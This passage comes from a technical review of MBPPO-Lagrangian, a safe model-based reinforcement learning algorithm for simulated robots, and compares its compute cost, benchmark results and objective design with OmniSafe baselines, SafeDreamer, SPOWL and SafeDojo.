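Jayant's thesis also analyzes which state features drive each action. It uses Integrated Gradients, a technique that scores how much each input to a neural network contributed to an output. Jayant presents the scores as evidence that the agent can deal with hazards when its state contains information about them. The scores can show that a hazard reading influenced an action, but the violation counts are more direct evidence of safe behavior, because a robot may react to a hazard and still drive into it.

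### Computing time

Training on a learned model replaces real steps with computation. Jayant and Bhatnagar measured how long each algorithm took:

| Algorithm | 450,000 real steps | Until convergence |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 188 seconds | 849 seconds |
| CPO | 266 seconds | 1,162 seconds |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | 21,421 seconds (about 6 hours) | within the same run |
| safe-LOOP | 183,156 seconds (about 51 hours) | not given |

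For the same number of real steps, MBPPO-Lagrangian took 114 times as long as PPO-Lagrangian. The more relevant comparison is time to convergence, where it took about 25 times as long. The model-free algorithms had the advantage of collecting data on eight CPUs at a time, while the model-based ones did not use multiprocessing. That cannot explain the whole gap, because even if eight CPUs had made PPO-Lagrangian eight times faster, it would have needed only about 6,800 seconds without them. Jayant and Bhatnagar note that MBPPO-Lagrangian could also collect data in parallel, but most of its time goes into training the models.

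In a fast simulator, PPO-Lagrangian clearly takes less time. On a physical robot, each step takes longer, so saving steps can make up for extra computation. MBPPO-Lagrangian spends about 20,600 more seconds on computation but takes about 1.55 million fewer steps, which saves one step for every 13 milliseconds of extra computation. If these figures carried over, it would finish sooner on any robot that takes fewer than about 75 steps per second. At ten steps per second, the steps it saves would take 43 hours.

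MBPPO-Lagrangian was almost nine times faster than safe-LOOP. It would still be faster after training, because safe-LOOP must plan every action with its models. MBPPO-Lagrangian needs its models only for training, and its finished policy is a small network that can pick an action almost immediately.

### Failure with the four-legged robot

Jayant and Bhatnagar also tried DoggoGoal1, the version of the task with the Doggo robot. MBPPO-Lagrangian had the lowest final reward of the four algorithms in their table:

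| Algorithm | Final reward per episode |
|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 21.3 ± 1.23 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.63 ± 0.46 |
| safe-LOOP | −0.14 ± 0.05 |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | −0.69 ± 0.06 |

A robot loses reward for moving away from the goal, and one that stood still would score 0. The negative score means that MBPPO-Lagrangian's policy, on average, left the robot farther from the goal than it started. The table doesn't report costs, but a low cost would mean little if the robot cannot do its task.

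Jayant and Bhatnagar blame cautious exploration. A robot that avoids hazards visits fewer kinds of states, so the same number of steps gives the models less varied data. To support this, they trained models on data from constrained and unconstrained agents and tracked the validation loss, the prediction error on data held back from training. The loss settled faster with the unconstrained agent's data, which they interpret as a sign of better exploration.

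The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The validation loss comes from PointGoal, where MBPPO-Lagrangian succeeds, and not from DoggoGoal. The held-back data also comes from the same runs as the training data, so the loss is a poor measure of the model's accuracy in states the robot has never visited, which are the states that matter if limited exploration is the problem.

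Poor models can also explain only part of the lost reward. PPO-Lagrangian has no model to learn, yet it earned less than 8% of what unconstrained PPO did, and its average return with Doggo in the 2019 benchmark was zero. Most of the loss therefore occurs without a model, and MBPPO-Lagrangian adds only the further drop from 1.63 to −0.69. Jayant and Bhatnagar do not report a run of an unconstrained model-based agent on DoggoGoal, which would help to separate the causes. If that agent also failed, the twelve-jointed body would be the more likely obstacle, and if it succeeded, there would be much stronger evidence that cautious exploration was responsible.

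## What does OmniSafe show, and what has followed?

OmniSafe once included a version of MBPPO-Lagrangian, but the current library does not, and its published benchmark has no score for the algorithm. The benchmark is still useful for judging the algorithms that Jayant and Bhatnagar chose for comparison. Later researchers also combined learned models with Lagrange multipliers but changed both. One of their papers contains what appears to be the only independent test of MBPPO-Lagrangian.

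### The algorithm's history in OmniSafe

OmniSafe is an open-source library from Peking University. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) presented it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* as shared infrastructure for research on safe reinforcement learning.

Weidong Huang added "mbppolag" and "safeloop" to OmniSafe in late November 2022, about six weeks after Jayant and Bhatnagar posted their paper, according to the project changelog reproduced on Safety CLI's *Omnisafe* web page. A month later Huang reworked the model-based code and added CAP, the adaptive penalty method of Ma and colleagues. An early OmniSafe README, the project's introductory page, lists CAP, MBPPOLag and SafeLOOP as the model-based algorithms users could run.

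In March 2023 the developers changed the library's architecture. Later release notes, also on Safety CLI, credit Huang with adding "model-based algorithms", which suggests the new architecture started without them. MBPPOLag did not return, and the four safe model-based entries in the registry in OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* are SafeLOOP, CCEPETS, RCEPETS and CAPPETS.

These release notes do not mention or explain the removal of MBPPOLag, so its absence from the registry is not evidence that it performed badly. The developers may not have rewritten it for the new architecture. A later OmniSafe README still lists the 2022 paper under model-based methods, but it also lists SMBPO and LA-MBDA there, and neither is in the registry. Being listed in the README therefore does not mean that users can run the algorithm.

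### The benchmark numbers

OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* gives results for the four registered methods, and its *On-Policy Algorithms* covers PPO-Lagrangian and other model-free methods. The model-free algorithms trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, while the model-based ones trained for 1 million steps with a cost limit of 1. PPOLag and TRPOLag are the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

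| Algorithm | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost | CarGoal1 reward | CarGoal1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 12.96 ± 6.95 | 25.80 ± 34.99 | 13.27 ± 9.26 | 21.72 ± 32.06 |
| TRPOLag | 18.51 ± 3.83 | 22.98 ± 8.45 | 27.04 ± 1.82 | 26.80 ± 5.64 |
| CPO | 20.46 ± 1.38 | 28.84 ± 7.76 | 25.52 ± 2.65 | 43.32 ± 14.35 |
| SafeLOOP | 22.94 ± 0.72 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 22.09 ± 0.30 | 0.16 ± 0.15 |
| CCEPETS | 24.98 ± 0.05 | 1.87 ± 1.27 | 27.60 ± 1.21 | 1.03 ± 0.29 |
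| RCEPETS | 25.39 ± 0.28 | 2.46 ± 0.58 | 29.08 ± 1.63 | 1.02 ± 0.88 |
| CAPPETS | 9.45 ± 8.62 | 0.64 ± 0.77 | 23.33 ± 6.34 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |

The last three methods build on PETS, the ensemble planner of Chua and colleagues. CCEPETS searches for high-reward plans among those that meet the cost limit, RCEPETS uses the more cautious cost estimate of Liu and colleagues, and CAPPETS adds the penalty of Ma and colleagues. All four model-based methods plan with their models while the robot is acting, so none is a substitute for MBPPO-Lagrangian.

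These scores are not comparable with Jayant and Bhatnagar's because the tasks, cost limits and numbers of training steps differ. OmniSafe used the standard level 1 tasks, with 8 hazards and 1,000-step episodes, while the paper's modified tasks had 15 hazards and 750-step episodes. OmniSafe's page also does not give the action repeat (how many simulator steps the robot holds each action), so its million steps may not equal a million steps elsewhere.

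Even within the table, comparisons between the model-free and model-based rows are unfair because OmniSafe's wrapper for model-based algorithms supplies the coordinates of every hazard, while the standard tasks supply lidar readings. This extra information may explain part of SafeLOOP's large advantage over PPOLag.

### How strong were the paper's rivals?

The model-free rows are easier to compare with each other, and they suggest that PPO-Lagrangian (PPOLag) was a fairly easy baseline to beat. TRPOLag earned 43% more reward than PPOLag on PointGoal1 and about twice as much on CarGoal1, at similar average costs. Jayant and Bhatnagar had treated the two methods as equally good, based on the 2019 benchmark. PPOLag's results also vary widely. Its average cost of 25.80 on PointGoal1 is close to the limit, but the standard deviation of 34.99 means that some of its policies or episodes far exceeded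 it.

PPOLag did much worse on the level 2 tasks, which are probably the ones that Jayant and Bhatnagar modified. On PointGoal2 its reward was 1.98, compared with 25.49 for PPO without a constraint, and its cost averaged 41.20. If PPO-Lagrangian did as badly on the modified tasks, matching its reward would be a small achievement. But the modified tasks may have been easier than standard level 2, because Jayant and Bhatnagar removed the vases.

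The choice of code may have mattered too. Jayant and Bhatnagar ran OpenAI's 2019 implementation of PPO-Lagrangian. The benchmark paper *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) compares that code with the Peking group's version and reports a ratio of average reward to average cost of 0.41 for OpenAI's and 0.64 for the group's. The ratio is crude because it favors low cost even when a policy is already within the limit. The group was also assessing its own work.

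Safe-LOOP may also be stronger than it looked in the 2022 paper, where it earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. In OmniSafe, it earned 83% of the reward of unconstrained PETS on PointGoal1 while incurring almost no cost. It had also outperformed PPO-Lagrangian in the paper that introduced it. OmniSafe trained it for more than twice as many steps as Jayant and Bhatnagar did, with roughly half as many hazards to avoid, so the results do not contradict each other. But they make it less likely that MBPPO-Lagrangian would outperform safe-LOOP on other tasks.

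### One clipped term or two

OmniSafe's PPOLag also has a different policy objective from the one in Jayant and Bhatnagar's paper. It first merges the reward and cost advantages into one number:

A = (Aᴿ − λAᶜ) / (1 + λ)

It then applies PPO's clipping once, to A. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy steps from growing as λ rises. Jayant and Bhatnagar instead clip the reward and cost terms separately, then subtract λ times the clipped cost term from the clipped reward term.

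Suppose an action earns more reward than average but also causes more harm, so that Aᴿ = Aᶜ = 1. If λ is 2, the harm outweighs the reward and A is −1/3, so training should make the action less likely. With ε = 0.2, the two objectives behave as follows:

| Probability relative to the old policy | OmniSafe's objective | Jayant and Bhatnagar's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | −0.50, and training lowers the probability | −1.20, and training has no effect on it |
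| 0.6 times | −0.27, and training leaves the probability alone | −0.60, and training lowers it further |

In the first row, OmniSafe's objective reverses an update that mistakenly made a harmful action more likely. In the second row, it stops reducing the action's probability once the action has become much less likely, as PPO is designed to do. The paper's version does neither because it takes the minimum, which is the wrong form of clipping for a cost.

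The single clipped term is therefore the better design for limiting policy changes. How much it would help MBPPO-Lagrangian is unknown, because neither source compares the two objectives experimentally. The difference in objectives is another reason not to treat OmniSafe's PPOLag scores as a rerun of the paper's baseline.

### SafeDreamer

Huang later led the development of *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a new model-based algorithm that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. It was designed to learn policies that almost never behave unsafely, including for robots that see only through cameras. Huang and colleagues argued that earlier methods, including MBPPO-Lagrangian, fell short of this because they predicted safety too inaccurately.

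SafeDreamer replaces the ensemble with a world model based on an earlier algorithm, DreamerV3. An encoder compresses each observation into a compact internal state, and a recurrent network carries information from earlier steps. The algorithm predicts the next internal state and uses it to estimate the observation, reward and cost. It can therefore learn costs from camera images, where a cost formula would be hard to write. MBPPO-Lagrangian has no recurrent network and must be given the cost function.

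Its rollouts last only 15 steps, but unlike MBPPO-Lagrangian's, they start from recorded observations rather than from the beginning of an episode, so they can cover dangers that arise late. A critic estimates the cost after the last step, whereas MBPPO-Lagrangian relies on β to allow for the missing steps.

Huang and colleagues built three versions:

- OSRP plans while the robot is acting, in much the same way as safe-LOOP.
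- OSRP-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to the planner, with the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues to reduce swings in cost.
- BSRP-Lag trains a policy on imagined rollouts and needs no planning afterwards, which makes it the closest to MBPPO-Lagrangian. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost.

The planner scales the cost of a short plan to a full episode, which is equivalent to the proportional limit that Jayant and Bhatnagar found too loose. The rule is much stricter here because the planner applies it to each plan separately, whereas MBPPO-Lagrangian compares the limit with an average over many rollouts, so safe rollouts can offset unsafe ones. For example, one predicted unsafe step in a 15-step plan scales to a cost of about 67 in a 1,000-step episode, so the planner would reject that plan under a limit of 2.

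OSRP-Lag also doesn't need β to update λ, because it uses the measured cost of real episodes. MBPPO-Lagrangian collects real episodes too and could use them to correct λ each time it returns to the outer loop, but Algorithm 1 updates λ only from imagined costs.

On five camera-based tasks, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues also found that cost did not fall when they stopped training the model to reconstruct its observations, so an accurate representation of the environment seems to matter for safety.

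### The independent test of MBPPO-Lagrangian

Huang and colleagues included MBPPO-Lagrangian in their comparison on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, using numerical states modified to make them easier to model. They took the model-free baselines from OmniSafe but used Jayant and Bhatnagar's own code for MBPPO-Lagrangian. They ran each algorithm five times.

In the reported results, MBPPO-Lagrangian's reward stopped rising once its cost had fallen to a fairly low level, and SafeDreamer did better on both reward and cost. The results for these two tasks appear only as curves, with no table of final scores. They confirm that MBPPO-Lagrangian can reduce cost outside the original experiments, but they do not test the claim that it needs fewer real steps than PPO-Lagrangian at the original limit.

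The settings also put MBPPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues lowered its cost limit from 18 to 2 but left β at 0.02. The product of the two is the limit that λ responds to, and it fell from 0.36 to 0.04 per imagined rollout. λ therefore rises if the policy takes more than about one unsafe step in every 25 rollouts. Scaling the limit of 2 by the rollout's share of a 1,000-step episode would have given 0.16, four times as much. Jayant and Bhatnagar had already found that reward is low when β is too small, so the stalled reward is roughly what one would expect from their results.

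A low limit also hurts Lagrangian methods that use no model. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, lowering the limit for PPO-Lagrangian from 25 to 2 cut its reward from 14.5 to 8.5 on PointGoal1 and from 18.4 to 3.5 on CarGoal1. Its cost on PointGoal1 was still 13.5, far over the new limit.

Huang and colleagues also enlarged the model-free baselines to four hidden layers of 512 units for a fairer comparison, but kept MBPPO-Lagrangian's policy at two layers of 64. The test is good evidence that SafeDreamer is better when the aim is almost zero cost, but weaker evidence about how MBPPO-Lagrangian performs when the limit allows some cost and the user has tuned β to match.

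### Planning with an adaptive limit

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces an algorithm called SPOWL and makes two criticisms of MBPPO-Lagrangian. The first is that MBPPO-Lagrangian uses its models only to generate data and not to plan. This is partly a matter of priorities, since a policy that does not plan can act faster. The second is that it depends on specially constructed lidar data, which makes it harder to apply to other benchmarks. This is a real restriction, since Jayant and Bhatnagar published no results with the standard states. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov did not run MBPPO-Lagrangian themselves.

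SPOWL's world model predicts rewards, costs and their long-term totals from an internal state, without reconstructing the observation. Adding reconstruction lowered reward and did not improve safety, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found for SafeDreamer. The kind of input may explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues tested reconstruction on camera images, while SPOWL used only numerical observations, which contain less irrelevant detail.

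SPOWL plans only three steps ahead, so a fixed cost limit causes the same kind of problem that led Jayant and Bhatnagar to introduce β. A limit of 1 per three-step plan would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, according to the SPOWL paper. Much smaller limits kept the robot safe but greatly reduced its reward. Adding a long-term cost estimate did not solve the problem, because the estimate was high early in training and stopped the robot from exploring.

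Their solution is to compare each plan with the current policy:

1. Simulate several action sequences from the policy and average their predicted reward and cost.
2. Search for sequences with at least that much reward and no more than that cost.
3. Take the first action of the resulting plan only if the long-term estimates rate it at least as good as the policy's action on both reward and cost. Otherwise follow the policy.

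This removes the need to choose a planning limit by hand. The policy still needs a limit of its own, which the authors set at 0.1 and enforce with an augmented Lagrangian. After 5 million steps on the standard tasks, the average reward and cost per episode were:

| Algorithm | PointGoal1 (reward / cost) | CarGoal1 (reward / cost) | DoggoGoal1 (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, no constraint | 27.5 / 52.3 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
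| SPOWL | 26.9 / 1.5 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 / 10.3 | 6.6 / 0 | 1.1 / 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 0 / 21.8 |

TD-MPC2 is the unconstrained algorithm that SPOWL builds on. SafeDreamer's rewards are surprisingly low given the results in its own paper. There, it received modified states on the numerical tasks, while here every algorithm received the robot's motion readings and lidar. As with MBPPO-Lagrangian, the form of the state may affect the results as much as the algorithm does.

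The DoggoGoal1 results help narrow down why MBPPO-Lagrangian failed with the four-legged robot. TD-MPC2 earned 27.9, so model-based learning can work on a robot with twelve joints. SPOWL earned 19.0 while keeping cost close to zero, so a robot can also learn a useful model while behaving cautiously. The failure could still be due to MBPPO-Lagrangian's particular networks, its long rollouts or its much shorter training.

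SPOWL does not remove the danger of early training, the problem that motivated MBPPO-Lagrangian. On DoggoGoal1, its final policy averaged 0.3 unsafe steps per episode, but over all of training it took about 143,000 unsafe steps, or 28.6 per 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 had a slightly lower rate, 24.9 per 1,000, but its robot never learned the task. The SPOWL paper describes violations in early training as the method's most notable limitation.

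Other researchers have applied the combination of world models and Lagrange multipliers to robot arms. In *SafeDojo*, Tang, Jia, Chu and their coauthors balance task reward against safety cost with a Lagrangian version of GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each attempt against a group of others instead of using a critic. SafeDojo's rate of safe task completion was 8.25 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline's on the first level of a simulated benchmark. It also had the highest average rate across five tasks on a physical Franka arm, whereas all the published tests of MBPPO-Lagrangian took place in simulation.
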